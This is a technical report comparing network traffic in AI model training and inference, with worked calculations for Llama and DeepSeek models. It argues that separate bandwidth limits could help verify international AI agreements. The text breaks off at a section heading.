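# Network traffic between AI chips in training and in inference, and the case for separate bandwidth limits

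## How a large model is spread over many chips

Large AI models run on many chips at once, and the chips must pass data to one another as they work. These chips are accelerators, processors built for AI arithmetic, such as NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Training produces a model by adjusting its internal numbers over a very large body of text, and inference runs the finished model to answer users' requests. Both need fast networks, but they load different parts of the network. Separate copies of a model in training exchange data about as large as the model itself, while a copy that serves users only takes in prompts and sends out answers, which are about a million times smaller.

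The difference interests researchers who work on verifying AI agreements between states, because an inspector might be able to tell from the amount of traffic alone that a group of chips is serving a model and not training one. An inspector who measures only volume would not need to read anything the operator wants to keep secret. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, nacicankaya argues that such agreements are unlikely to succeed without credible verification.

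### Weights, tokens and layers

A language model consists of a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. Text enters as tokens, units of about four characters of English. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and sends that list through a stack of layers, each of which changes it a little. The list that represents a token between two layers is its activation. In Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights, an activation has 8,192 numbers (Singhania, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding and Improving Communication Performance in Multi-node LLM Inference*), which take up 16 kilobytes at two bytes per number.

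A layer has an attention part, in which each token draws on the tokens before it, and a feed-forward part, which transforms each token separately. Almost all the arithmetic consists of multiplying activations by matrices of weights. *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, treats a layer as two such matrices for counting purposes. The first expands the activation into a longer list, and the second returns it to its original length. Accelerators suit this work. *How to Think About TPUs*, another chapter of the same book, describes a TPU as basically a core for matrix multiplication attached to a stack of fast memory.

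### What the chips compute in training and in inference

A training step starts with a forward pass, in which a batch of text, often millions of tokens, goes through all the layers and the model predicts each next token. A single number, the loss, measures how bad the predictions were. The backward pass then goes through the layers in reverse and computes how a small change in each weight would change the loss. The result is the gradient, which contains one correction per weight and so is about as large as the full set of weights. An optimizer, the rule for applying these corrections, updates the weights, and the next step begins.

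How To Scale Your Model uses the example of LLaMA-3 70B, which Meta trained on 15 trillion tokens. With batches of 16 million tokens, about 19,000 TPU v5p chips (an older Google generation) could do this training in roughly 17 days. It would take about 940,000 steps, or one every second and a half, and after each step all copies of the model must have the same new weights.

Inference needs only the forward pass, so it produces no gradients and changes no weights. Xu, Kandadi Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Communication Patterns in Distributed Large Language Model Inference*, divide it into the usual two phases. In prefill, the model reads the whole prompt, many tokens at once, and stores each token's keys and values, which are intermediate results of attention, in the KV cache. In decoding, the model writes its answer one token at a time. Each new token passes through all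 the layers, uses the cached results instead of recomputing them for earlier tokens, and adds its own entry to the cache.

A chip has to read the model's weights from its memory before it can multiply anything by them. In prefill, one such reading serves thousands of tokens, and the speed of the arithmetic is the limit. In decoding, it serves only one token for each request in progress, and the chip mostly waits for its memory. Singhania and colleagues timed a matrix multiplication modelled on a layer of the 70-billion-weight Llama. It took 108 milliseconds with 32,768 tokens, as in prefill, and 0.61 milliseconds with 32 tokens, as in decoding, which is almost six times as long per token.

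### Why one copy needs several chips

A copy of a model is one complete set of its weights. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights at two bytes each, which take up 810 gigabytes. Singhania and colleagues ran it on servers with four 80-gigabyte GPUs each, and the smallest configuration they tested used 16 GPUs in four servers.

Chips have more memory now, but models have grown too. NVIDIA's current GPU, Rubin, has 288 gigabytes of memory, and the company quotes its performance on models with one and two trillion weights. Storing two trillion weights at two bytes each takes 14 of these GPUs. Compressed to half a byte each, the weights still need four, with little room left for the KV caches of users' requests.

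Training takes still more memory because the optimizer stores data of its own. *How To Scale Your Model* counts ten bytes per weight with Adam, a widely used optimizer: two for the weight and eight for two running averages. At that rate, a chip with 96 gigabytes can hold a model of at most about 9 billion weights, and fewer in practice because the activations also need space. A model with two trillion weights would take up 20 terabytes, nearly all the memory in a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs. NVIDIA assumes a model with ten trillion weights for its training projections. One copy of that model would fill about five racks during training, but would fit into a quarter of one rack for serving at half a byte per weight.

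Operators also spread a model over more chips than its size requires, to make it faster. If decoding mostly consists of reading weights from memory, two chips that each read half the weights should finish sooner than one chip that reads them all. When Singhania and colleagues halved the matrix in their decoding test, as splitting it over two chips would, the time fell from 0.61 to 0.36 milliseconds. The second figure excludes the time two chips would need to combine their results.

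### Four kinds of parallelism

Data parallelism runs several copies of the model on different parts of the batch. Each copy computes a gradient from its own text, and the copies then combine their gradients in an all-reduce, which leaves every participating chip with the sum. In a common variant, fully sharded data parallelism, each chip permanently stores only a slice of the weights and fetches the rest layer by layer just before it needs them. This saves a lot of memory and, according to How To Scale Your Model, doesn't change the balance between communication and computation. Copies that serve users can also run in parallel, but they answer different requests and have no gradients to combine.

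Tensor parallelism splits every layer, so each chip holds part of each matrix and computes a partial result for every token. The chips then add up these partial results in an all-reduce. Xu and colleagues count two such all-reduces of activations per layer. The chips must wait for each one to finish, whereas data parallelism can all-reduce gradients in the background while the backward pass continues with other layers. Tensor parallelism therefore depends on very fast links.

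With pipeline parallelism, each chip holds a group of consecutive layers, called a stage, and sends the activations from its last layer to the next chip. Traffic is light because it occurs only between neighbouring stages. The drawback is that chips later in the pipeline are idle until work reaches them.

In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer contains many sub-networks, called experts, and each token uses only a few of them. Expert parallelism places the experts on different chips, so a token's activation has to travel to the chips that hold its experts, and the results have to travel back. The chips that exchange data change from token to token. In its technical description of the Rubin generation, NVIDIA says this traffic is frequent and bursty, and that any chip in the group may send to any other.

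Large systems combine these methods. Xu and colleagues describe a common arrangement that uses tensor parallelism within a server and pipeline parallelism between servers, which puts the heaviest traffic on the fastest links.

### The two levels of network

Manufacturers tend to state the bandwidth of links between neighbouring chips in bytes per second and that of ordinary network connections in bits per second, and the two units are easy to confuse. One byte is eight bits, so 1.6 terabits per second (1.6 Tb/s, with a small b) is 200 gigabytes per second (200 GB/s). NVIDIA also tends to add the two directions of a link together, which doubles the stated figure.

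Current data centres have fast links within a server or rack, called scale-up, and slower links between racks, called scale-out. NVIDIA's main product of 2026, the Vera Rubin NVL72, is a rack of 72 GPUs. NVIDIA lists 3 TB/s per GPU for NVLink, the fast network inside the rack, and 0.45 TB/s per GPU for the network outside it. These figures add both directions together, and the totals for the whole rack are 216 TB/s inside and 32.4 TB/s to the outside. Each GPU can therefore send 1,500 GB/s to its neighbours in the rack and 225 GB/s to the rest of the data centre, a little under seven times as much inside the rack as outside it.

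Many documents still contain older figures for the same machine. The launch specification listed 3.6 TB/s for NVLink. NVIDIA has since lowered that and raised the outside network's figure from 28.8 to 32.4 TB/s per rack, as the Hungarian magazine PCWPlus reported in November 2026 in *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait*. With the earlier figures, the ratio of NVLink to outside bandwidth was nine to one, the same as in the previous generation, Blackwell.

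Google instead joins thousands of chips in one fast network, and speed drops more steeply at its edge. The TPU 8t, the training chip that Google presented in April 2026, has 19.2 Tb/s per chip on the fast network and 400 Gb/s beyond it, according to ITPro's *Google Cloud announces eighth-generation TPUs, boasting AI training and inference leaps*. That is 2,400 GB/s against 50 GB/s, or 48 to one (24 to one if the first number adds both directions and the second does not). Up to 9,600 of these chips share one fast network. The TPU 8i, a sister chip for serving, comes in groups of up to 1,152, according to *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026).

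### Traffic within a pod and traffic across its uplink

In this report, a pod is a group of chips with fast links between them that is large enough to hold and run at least one copy of a model. For most present models, a Rubin rack is large enough, as is a group of 9,600 TPUs. The uplink is the connection between the pod and everything outside it. A Rubin rack's uplink is the combined outside links of all 72 GPUs.

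Some uplink traffic travels only to other pods or storage in the same building, and network engineers call this east-west traffic. The rest, called north-south traffic, passes between the data centre and the outside world. It includes users' prompts, the answers and the operator's administrative access. According to nacicankaya, north-south traffic is substantially lower in volume, and bandwidth needs differ by orders of magnitude between types of traffic.

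The rest of this report depends on the distinction between traffic among the chips that share one copy of the model and traffic that crosses a pod's uplink. Tensor, pipeline and expert parallelism cause the first kind in both training and inference. Data parallelism in training causes the second kind when the copies are in different pods. A pod that serves users from its own complete copy has no gradients to send, and in the simplest case only prompts and answers cross its uplink. The claim that inference needs far less bandwidth than training is about the uplink.

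Inference depends on fast links inside the pod. Xu and colleagues write that communication takes up a larger share of the running time in inference than in training, because decoding gives the chips little computation to do while they wait for data. Google evidently considers fast internal links worth paying for in a serving chip. Its TPU 8i has a new network layout that lets data travel between any two of 1,024 chips in at most seven hops. Gupta and Mugazambi calculate that the training chip's layout would need up to 16.

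The size of the pod also affects which traffic crosses the uplinks. The ten-trillion-weight model in NVIDIA's projection would need about five Rubin racks for a single copy in training, so some of the traffic within that copy would cross uplinks, in addition to any gradients exchanged between copies. A group of 9,600 TPU 8t chips, by contrast, has about two petabytes of memory, enough for about twenty training copies of the same model at ten bytes per weight. Those copies could combine their gradients over the fast network without using the uplinks.

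## What training sends between copies of a model

When copies of a model train in different pods, the gradients they exchange make up nearly all the traffic on the uplinks.

### One data-parallel step

Suppose each pod holds one copy of the model. Each pod computes gradients from its share of the batch. The pods then average these gradients, weight by weight, and each applies the same average to its own copy. The next step has to wait for this update because its forward pass needs the new weights.

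The size of a full gradient set is the number of weights times the bytes per gradient, usually two or four. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this payload from the network traffic, which also depends on how the chips sum the gradients. In the simplest scheme, each pod sends one gradient set to a central server at every step and receives one averaged set back. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, use this as their baseline. A pod can send and receive less only by compressing its gradients or by exchanging them less often than every step, as in DiLoCo.

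The central server would have to handle the traffic of all pods at once, so operators generally prefer a ring all-reduce. The N pods form a ring and cut the gradient into N slices. Each pod passes a slice to its neighbour, which adds its own numbers and passes the sum on. After N−1 such moves, every pod holds one slice of the finished total, and another N−1 moves carry the finished slices round to everyone. Each move transfers 1/N of the gradient, so every pod sends, and also receives,

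2(N−1)/N × the size of the gradient set.

For two pods this is exactly one set each way. For 128 pods it is 1.98 sets.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, show that N chips passing partial sums to one another need at least 2(N−1) messages for each number they add up. At least N−1 messages must arrive before any chip can have the full sum, and then each of the other N−1 chips needs at least one more to receive it. They also note that network switches that do the adding themselves can roughly halve the load, so that each chip sends and receives about one set of gradients.

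### Weights in sharded training

Fully sharded data parallelism, or ZeRO-3, also requires chips to fetch weights from one another. *ZeRO++* (2023) lists three transfers per step, each as large as the model. The chips gather the weights for the forward pass and then discard them, gather them again for the backward pass, and combine the gradients so that each chip receives the total for its own slice. An ordinary all-reduce amounts to two such transfers, so *ZeRO* (2019) puts the volume at 1.5 times that of ordinary data parallelism. This is compatible with the finding in *How To Scale Your Model* that sharding leaves the balance between communication and computation unchanged, because the additional gather takes place during the forward pass, when ordinary data parallelism sends nothing.

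Operators can avoid much of the extra traffic. When Meta trained Llama 3, it kept the gathered weights in memory after the forward pass, which avoided gathering them again for the backward pass (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). *ZeRO++* avoids the second gather between servers by storing an extra copy of the weights in each server, and it also sends numbers at lower precision. Together, these changes reduce the traffic between servers from 3 times the model's size to 0.75 times.

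An operator with slow uplinks could also shard the weights only within each pod and run plain data parallelism between pods, which How To Scale Your Model describes as the typical arrangement for TPUs. The weights then never cross the uplink, so the minimum traffic to consider when setting a limit is still one gradient set each way, whether or not the training is sharded.

### The example of Llama 3.1 405B

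Developers often leave their parallelism and network layout out of technical reports, as Avesani and colleagues complain. Meta published both for Llama 3.1 405B, which makes a full calculation possible, although the model dates from 2024 and is dense, meaning that every token uses all the weights.

For much of the training, Meta used 16,384 H100 GPUs and ran 128 copies of the model. Each copy had 128 GPUs, with every layer split over the eight GPUs of a server and the layers spread over 16 servers. Scher and Thiergart treat each of these groups as a pod. At two bytes per gradient, 405 billion weights make 810 GB, which each pod must send and receive in every step. (They print 812 GB.)

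The amount of arithmetic determines how long a step takes. Each copy processed 16 sequences of 8,192 tokens per step, or 16.8 million tokens across 128 copies. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token. The forward pass needs two, a multiplication and an addition, and the backward pass needs four, because it must compute gradients for both the weights and the activations. One step takes 6 × 405 billion × 16.8 million, or about 4.1 × 10^19 operations. Meta measured 400 trillion operations per second (400 TFLOP/s) on each GPU, or 6.6 × 10^18 for the cluster. At that rate, a step takes 6.2 seconds.

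An average of 810 GB every 6.2 seconds is about 131 GB/s in each direction per pod, or 1 GB/s per chip. In the same step, the pod takes in 131,072 tokens of training text. Scher and Thiergart put that text at 278 kilobytes, which makes the gradients almost three million times as large as the text.

The real traffic was probably higher. Meta combined its gradients at four bytes each for numerical stability, and its sharding also required gathering the weights. If each happened once per step, with two-byte weights, a pod sent about 2.4 TB per step, or 390 GB/s. That is 3 GB/s per chip, still a small part of the 50 GB/s that each GPU's network link could carry. The top layer of Meta's network, which connected blocks of 3,072 GPUs, had only a seventh of the full bandwidth. Meta's engineers made data parallelism the outermost of their methods, the one that may span the most distant parts of the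 network, because it tolerates delay best.

### A rule for any dense model

Most of these quantities cancel out. Let P be the number of weights, b the number of tokens that one pod processes per step, and C the operations per second that the pod actually achieves. The gradient set has 2P bytes, and the step lasts 6Pb/C seconds. Dividing the first by the second gives the traffic in each direction:

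2P ÷ (6Pb/C) = C/(3b) bytes per second.

P cancels out because a model with twice as many weights has twice as many gradients to send, but each step also takes twice as long. For the Llama pods, C is 128 × 400 trillion, or 5.12 × 10^16, and b is 131,072. The rule gives 130 GB/s, which matches the longer calculation apart from rounding.

*How To Scale Your Model* also finds, by a different derivation, that the bandwidth requirement doesn't depend on model size. It calculates that each pod must process more than C divided by the uplink's bandwidth in tokens per step to keep the network from slowing the computation. This threshold is three times the earlier rule's C/(3b). A factor of two arises because the ring sends almost two sets of gradients, while the earlier rule counts one. The remaining factor of 1.5 comes from limiting the exchange to the backward pass, which takes two thirds of the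 step. For the TPU v5p, with 6.25 GB/s per chip between pods, the threshold is about 71,000 tokens per pod. A run that splits two million tokens per step between two pods has fourteen times that many per pod, so ordinary data-centre links are more than sufficient for this kind of training.

Mixture-of-experts models need more bandwidth. The amount of arithmetic depends on the active weights, those a token uses, but the gradient set covers all the weights, so C/(3b) must be multiplied by the ratio of total to active weights. With realistic batches, each pod's tokens use every expert, so a pod can't leave any experts out of the gradients it sends. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a recent example. The larger version of the model, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion weights, of which 49 billion are active for each token, and its largest training batches had 94.4 million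 tokens. Divided over 128 pods, such a batch would give each pod about 740,000 tokens. Each token goes to six of the 384 selectable experts in a layer, so each expert would process over 11,000 of a pod's tokens per step on average.

V4-Pro's ratio of total to active weights is almost 33. DeepSeek halved the volume of its expert gradients by reducing them to two bytes each. If every gradient takes two bytes, a full set is 3.2 TB. On the Llama cluster, at the same speed per chip, a step would take 4.2 seconds, and each pod would have to send about 760 GB/s. That is nearly six times the Llama figure, even though each pod would process more than five times as many tokens per step. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) makes a rougher estimate for the older DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights. It assumes a ten-second step, which gives 134 GB/s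 each way.

### Why the batch cannot grow at will

According to the rule, giving each pod more tokens per step reduces traffic. With a fixed number of pods, this means a larger total batch, which has diminishing returns for training. A gradient is an estimate from a sample of text, and a larger sample makes it less noisy. Beyond the critical batch size, the estimate is already accurate enough that more text in the same step adds little. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) defines this size broadly as the largest batch for which doubling the batch still almost halves the number of steps.

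Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, use a formula for the cost of going further. If D_min is the smallest amount of text that can bring a model to a given loss, then training with batch size B takes

D = D_min × (1 + B/B_crit)

tokens. At the critical batch size the run needs twice the minimum. At ten times the critical size it needs eleven times the minimum, so an operator who moved from one to the other would use 5.5 times as much text and computation. The traffic per second would fall to a tenth. But the number of steps would fall by only 45 per cent, and since each step moves one full gradient set, the total number of bytes would fall by no more than that. There is also a smallest possible number of steps, which no batch size can reduce.

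Critical batch sizes rise as training runs grow. Bergsma and colleagues trained hundreds of small language models and found that the critical size depends on the amount of training text, not the size of the model. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) describes earlier work that also attributes the increase mostly to text. In one fit that Bergsma and colleagues quote, ten times as much text raises the critical size about threefold. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph derive a slower increase from theory, in which a thousand times as much computation supports a batch only about three times as large.

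Actual batches have grown faster than that. DeepSeek's batch of 94.4 million tokens is 5.6 times Meta's 16.8 million. The Muon optimizer, which DeepSeek used for most of the weights, may have helped. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* found that Muon's saving in tokens over Adam didn't shrink as batches grew. The formulas come from much smaller models, so treating any particular batch size as a ceiling would be unwise.

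Adding pods without enlarging the total batch raises the traffic per pod, which is a disadvantage for the operator. Meta also trained Llama on half the cluster, with 64 copies and the same total batch. Each copy then processed twice as many tokens per step as it did with 128 copies, and each step took 11.6 seconds at the speed Meta measured. By the rule, each pod's traffic was about 70 GB/s. Doubling the cluster to 128 copies nearly doubled that traffic. If clusters keep growing faster than the batches they can use, gradient traffic per pod will rise.

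### Pipeline parallelism between pods

An operator could also split one copy of the model across pods by placing different layers in different pods. For each token, neighboring pods then send one activation forward and, in the backward pass, one gradient of the same size back, instead of exchanging gradients for all the weights. In Llama 3.1 405B, an activation has 16,384 numbers, or 33 kilobytes at two bytes each. A token needs only 17 bits, because the model's vocabulary has about 128,000 entries. The activation is therefore about 15,000 times as large as the token, and the gradient doubles the amount sent.

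How this compares with data parallelism depends on how many weights each pod holds. If d is the length of an activation and p is the number of weights in the pod, the traffic across one boundary is dC/(3p) in each direction. For a pod that holds as many weights as all of Llama, this is 0.7 GB/s, almost 190 times less than the gradient traffic in data parallelism. Scher and Thiergart consider such a case, a model 128 times as deep as Llama with one part in each of 128 pods. They also point out that activations grow more slowly than models, so pipelines need relatively less bandwidth for larger models.

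For a model of Llama's size, the saving is much smaller, because each pod would hold only a few layers and tokens would pass through it faster. The table applies the two rules to the Llama cluster and assumes the chips maintain their speed. A pod in the middle of a pipeline has two boundaries, so it sends activations to one neighbour and gradients to the other.

| Pods per copy | Copies | Weight gradients sent (GB/s) | Pipeline traffic sent (GB/s) | Total per pod (GB/s) |
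|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128 | 130 | 0 | 130 |
| 8 | 16 | 16 | 11 | 27 |
| 32 | 4 | 4 | 44 | 48 |
| 126 | 1 | 0 | 174 | 174 |

The best of these mixtures sends about a fifth as much as data parallelism alone, but one layer per pod is worse than no pipeline. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph similarly conclude, in general terms, that combining the methods on a large cluster takes less bandwidth than extending any one of them.

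The mixture also wastes computing time. A pipeline processes its tokens in portions called micro-batches. In a simple schedule with K stages and m micro-batches, the chips are idle for (K−1)/(K−1+m) of the time. Eight Llama pods contain 128 servers. If each server were a stage and each sequence a micro-batch, a copy would have 128 stages and 128 micro-batches, and its chips would be idle about half the time. Better schedules reduce the idle time, but the one that eliminates it needs at least 2K−1 micro-batches, or 255 in this case. A larger batch would supply them, subject to the limits on batch size above.

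Newer designs change these numbers in both directions. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has activations of only 7,168 numbers, less than half of Llama's, although it has four times as many weights. But it carries a set of activations four times wider than that from layer to layer, and DeepSeek reports that this increases traffic between pipeline stages. If the whole set crosses the boundary, a token takes 57 kilobytes each way. V4-Pro also needs much less arithmetic per token than Llama, so a pod of the same speed would pass on more tokens per second.

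### Average and peak rates

These figures are averages over a whole step, but traffic on the links is rarely steady. In plain data parallelism, the links carry no gradients during the forward pass. If a pod splits its share into several micro-batches and adds up the gradients locally, as Meta's did, the final sums appear only during the last micro-batch's backward pass. With 16 micro-batches in a 6.2-second step, that pass lasts about a quarter of a second. Each chip's part of the gradient set is 6.3 GB, so sending it all during that pass would take about 24 GB/s per chip, compared with an average of 1 GB/s over the whole step. At the full 50 GB/s of its link, a chip would finish in 0.13 seconds and leave the link idle for 98 per cent of the step.

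What an inspector sees therefore depends on the measurement interval. Sarbakysh and Moskvin sampled traffic every 15 seconds in their own training tests and averaged it over five minutes. Their graphs show a flat line, but they explain that the links carried rapid bursts close to their maximum speed. A high peak also doesn't prove that chips are exchanging gradients. Meta's clusters regularly saved the model's state to storage, which saturated the storage network for short periods.

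An operator can flatten the traffic peaks by sending gradients more slowly, but this delays the next step. With a 13 GB/s uplink, a Llama pod would need 62 seconds for each exchange, ten times the length of a normal step. At full speed, the same pod completes about 580 steps an hour and sends about 470 TB of gradients in that time, regardless of how it spreads them within each step.

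## What inference sends: prompts in, answers out

The prompts and answers that cross a serving pod's uplink are mostly text, which takes up far less space than a set of gradients.

### Why copies that serve users work alone

A model's answer depends only on its weights, the prompt, and what it has already written. Every copy has the same weights, and serving doesn't change them, so once a prompt reaches one copy, that copy has everything it needs to finish the answer. Training changes the weights at every step, so if copies stopped averaging their gradients, their weights would diverge. Sarbakysh and Moskvin conclude that an operator can isolate serving copies from one another and still serve users.

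Operators coordinate their copies a little. Software called a router picks a copy for each request, which requires data on how busy the copies are. A record of which copy handled the earlier part of a conversation also helps, because that copy may still hold the KV cache. *A Brief Overview of Agentic Workloads*, by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, describes routers that send each conversation back to the chips holding its cache. These status messages are short and take far less bandwidth than moving the KV cache itself between pods.

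AI agents that work in teams also send each other their results as text. The text becomes part of the receiving agent's prompt, whichever pods the two run on.

### The size of a token

A computer represents each token as its number in the model's vocabulary. Llama 3.1's vocabulary has 128,000 entries, so that number takes 17 bits, or slightly more than two bytes. The same token takes about four bytes as text. A prompt of 4,000 tokens, roughly 3,000 English words, is therefore 8.5 KB as token numbers and 16 KB as text.

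Compression can shrink this traffic further. Scher and Thiergart expect less than one bit per token, which is plausible for a model's own answers if the receiver has the same model. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) checked answers by rerunning the model with the same random seed, and more than 98 per cent of the tokens matched. Where they differed, there were usually only two or three candidates. A receiver who reran the model would need to be sent only the exceptions, about a sixth of a bit per token. But the receiver would have to repeat all the computation, so this is a theoretical minimum and impractical for running a service. People's prompts are harder to predict, and ordinary compression software reduces English text to perhaps a third of its size.

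Web formats increase the number of bytes sent. Chat services usually stream an answer one token at a time, and each token travels in its own message with an identifier, a time stamp and the model's name. nacicankaya counts 228 characters in such a message for the single word "Hello" and rounds up to 250 bytes per token, almost 120 times the 17 bits. Encryption adds about twenty bytes per message, and network headers add at least forty. These additions are large relative to a single token but negligible relative to a whole prompt.

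The operator can keep most of this packaging off a pod's uplink by adding it on web servers elsewhere. According to nacicankaya, providers typically end the users' encrypted connections at the edge of their own delivery network, before the traffic reaches the data centre. The same answer could take 2 bytes per token or more than 250, depending on where the operator adds the packaging.

### Why a pod reads faster than it writes

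*Human-less LLM Serving* (Lian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calculates the arithmetic limit on prefill and the memory bandwidth limit on decoding for a model with 7 billion weights on an A100, an older NVIDIA GPU. Each token takes two operations per weight, or 14 billion operations. The chip can do 312 trillion operations per second, enough for about 22,000 tokens per second. The weights take up 14 GB and the memory delivers 2,039 GB/s, so the chip can read all the weights about 145 times per second.

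In prefill, the chip can approach its arithmetic limit of 22,000 tokens per second. When it decodes for a single user, it produces only one token each time it reads the model's weights from memory, so it generates at most 145 tokens per second and uses less than one per cent of its arithmetic capacity.

Operators narrow this difference by decoding many requests together. With about 150 requests in a batch, each reading of the weights yields about 150 tokens, and in theory the two limits are equal. In practice the batch often can't get that large, because each request has its own KV cache, which takes up memory and which the chip must also read for every new token. Mixture-of-experts models need still larger batches. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, each token uses only 1/64 of a layer's selectable experts, so a batch of 64 requests gives each expert an average of one token to process per reading of its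 weights.

Users' patience also limits batch size, because everyone in a large batch waits longer for each token. In an example from SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, raising each user's speed from about 25 to 260 tokens per second cut each GPU's throughput from about 5,900 to 200. Lian and colleagues measured a similar trade-off on a server with eight H20 GPUs. With 64,000-token prompts, a tight limit on the wait for the first token reduced throughput from 5,130 to 2,050 tokens per second. With 8,000-token prompts, throughput fell by only 15 per cent. Agents that call a model automatically may not need such limits, so an operator serving them can run closer to maximum throughput.

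### The throughput of a whole pod

Scher and Thiergart use Meta's measurements of Llama 3.1 405B on 16 GPUs, which processed about 5,000 tokens per second in prefill and 1,000 in decoding. Scaled up proportionally, a pod of 128 GPUs would read 40,000 tokens per second and write 8,000. At 17 bits per token, that is 85 KB/s in and 17 KB/s out. They describe the scaling from 16 GPUs to 128 as a major source of error, because each chip may do more work in a larger group. They note that Meta's figures were higher than others then available, which suited them because they wanted an upper bound for inference.

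The bound is now much too low. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that a server with eight H800 GPUs, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, averaged 73,700 input tokens per second in prefill or 14,800 output tokens per second in decoding. The developers of SGLang, an open-source program for serving models, ran the same DeepSeek models on other hardware. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports 52,300 input and 22,300 output tokens per second for a server with eight H100s. Some months later, LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* (2025) reported 26,156 and 13,386 for each GPU in a Blackwell rack.

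SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* gives more recent results from InferenceX, the company's public benchmark. They cover DeepSeek-V4-Pro in May 2026, with prompts of 8,192 tokens and answers of 1,024. The best GB300 result was 11,056 tokens per second per GPU, counting input and output together. Of the 32 GPUs in that test, 24 did only prefill and 8 did only decoding, so we can calculate a rate for each phase.

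| Model and chip | Read per chip (tokens/s) | Written per chip (tokens/s) | Pod of 128, only reading | Pod of 128, only writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, H100 (Scher and Thiergart) | 313 | 63 | 85 KB/s | 17 KB/s |
| DeepSeek V3/R1, H800 (DeepSeek's own service) | 9,200 | 1,850 | 2.5 MB/s | 0.5 MB/s |
| DeepSeek V3/R1, H100 (LMSYS) | 6,500 | 2,800 | 1.8 MB/s | 0.8 MB/s |
| DeepSeek V3/R1, GB200 (LMSYS) | 26,200 | 13,400 | 7.1 MB/s | 3.6 MB/s |
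| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GB300 (SemiAnalysis) | 13,100 | 4,900 | 3.6 MB/s | 1.3 MB/s |

The last two columns assume 17 bits per token, which is also enough for DeepSeek's vocabulary. The newer systems process 20 to 80 times as many input tokens per chip as in the Llama figures and generate 30 to 200 times as many output tokens. Much of the increase comes from the models, since DeepSeek-R1 uses 37 billion weights for each token while Llama uses all 405 billion, so R1 needs about an eleventh of the arithmetic. The rest comes from lower numerical precision, newer chips and better software.

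Processing input tokens (prefill) is still faster than generating output tokens, but by less than the Llama figures suggest. Karvonen and colleagues estimate that prefill is usually three to five times as fast. In the LMSYS and SemiAnalysis tests, it is two to three times as fast. DeepSeek's figures give a factor of five, but its input count includes cached tokens, which the system didn't have to process. Without them, the factor is a little over two.

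Even the highest rate in the table, 7.1 MB/s, is only 57 megabits per second, which many home internet connections can carry.

### From maximum rates to actual traffic

A pod can't reach both maximum rates at once, because time spent reading prompts is not available for writing answers. Suppose it reads P tokens per second in prefill and writes D tokens per second in decoding, and an average request has i tokens of input and o tokens of output. Each request then takes i/P seconds of the pod's time for reading and o/D seconds for writing. The share of time spent on prefill is

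(i/P) ÷ (i/P + o/D),

and the pod completes 1 ÷ (i/P + o/D) requests per second.

If each request has 4,000 tokens in and 500 out, the Llama pod, with P = 40,000 and D = 8,000, takes 0.1 seconds to read the prompt (prefill) and 0.0625 seconds to write the answer. It therefore spends 62 per cent of its time on prefill and completes 6.2 requests per second. It takes in about 24,600 tokens per second (52 KB/s) and sends out about 3,080 (6.5 KB/s). Eight times as much text arrives as leaves because the prompts are eight times as long as the answers. P and D don't affect that ratio, but they determine how many requests the pod can handle and set the ceilings of 85 KB/s in and 17 KB/s out, which it would approach if it spent all its time reading or all its time writing.

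When prompts are short and answers are long, the same pod sends more data than it receives. With 500 tokens in and 4,000 out, which is common when a model reasons at length before it answers, the pod spends only 2 per cent of its time on prefill. It receives 2 KB/s and sends 16.6 KB/s, almost its maximum sending rate.

The formula also works when an operator assigns some chips to prefill and others to decoding, with the share of chips replacing the share of time. It is slightly pessimistic for systems that mix both kinds of work on one chip, because prefill can use arithmetic capacity that would otherwise be idle while decoding waits for memory.

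DeepSeek has published enough about one day of its service to test the formula. In 24 hours at the end of February 2025, its V3 and R1 models took in 608 billion tokens and wrote 168 billion, according to Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025). They ran on an average of 226.75 servers, according to a translation of the company's statement in DeepSeek AI Insights' *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025). Each server therefore took in about 31,000 tokens per second and wrote about 8,600. With DeepSeek's rates of 73,700 for P and 14,800 for D, the formula gives the same two numbers if prefill takes 42 per cent of server time. The match is so close that DeepSeek probably calculated both rates from the same day's traffic. If so, they are averages under real demand and lower than what the servers could do at full load.

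For 128 of these GPUs, the actual traffic is 1.1 MB/s in and 0.3 MB/s out. The whole service ran on about 1,800 GPUs. Users received 20 to 22 tokens per second, so more than 90,000 answers must have been in progress at a typical moment. At 17 bits per token, the service's total traffic was about 15 MB/s in and 4 MB/s out. The network link of a single GPU in Meta's Llama cluster could carry over 3,000 times the incoming traffic.

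nacicankaya uses the same DeepSeek rates to estimate the output of 256 GPUs, in 32 servers, and assumes that 26 of the servers do decoding. With web packaging, the result is 96 MB/s. DeepSeek's actual traffic implies that only 18 or 19 of 32 servers would be decoding, which lowers the estimate to about 69 MB/s. Packaging matters far more here than the division of servers, since the same tokens at 17 bits would take about 0.6 MB/s.

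Demand also changes over the day. DeepSeek used up to 278 servers at the busiest time and moved some of them to research and training at night. The same machines can therefore serve users and train a model within hours.

### Agents and cached prompts

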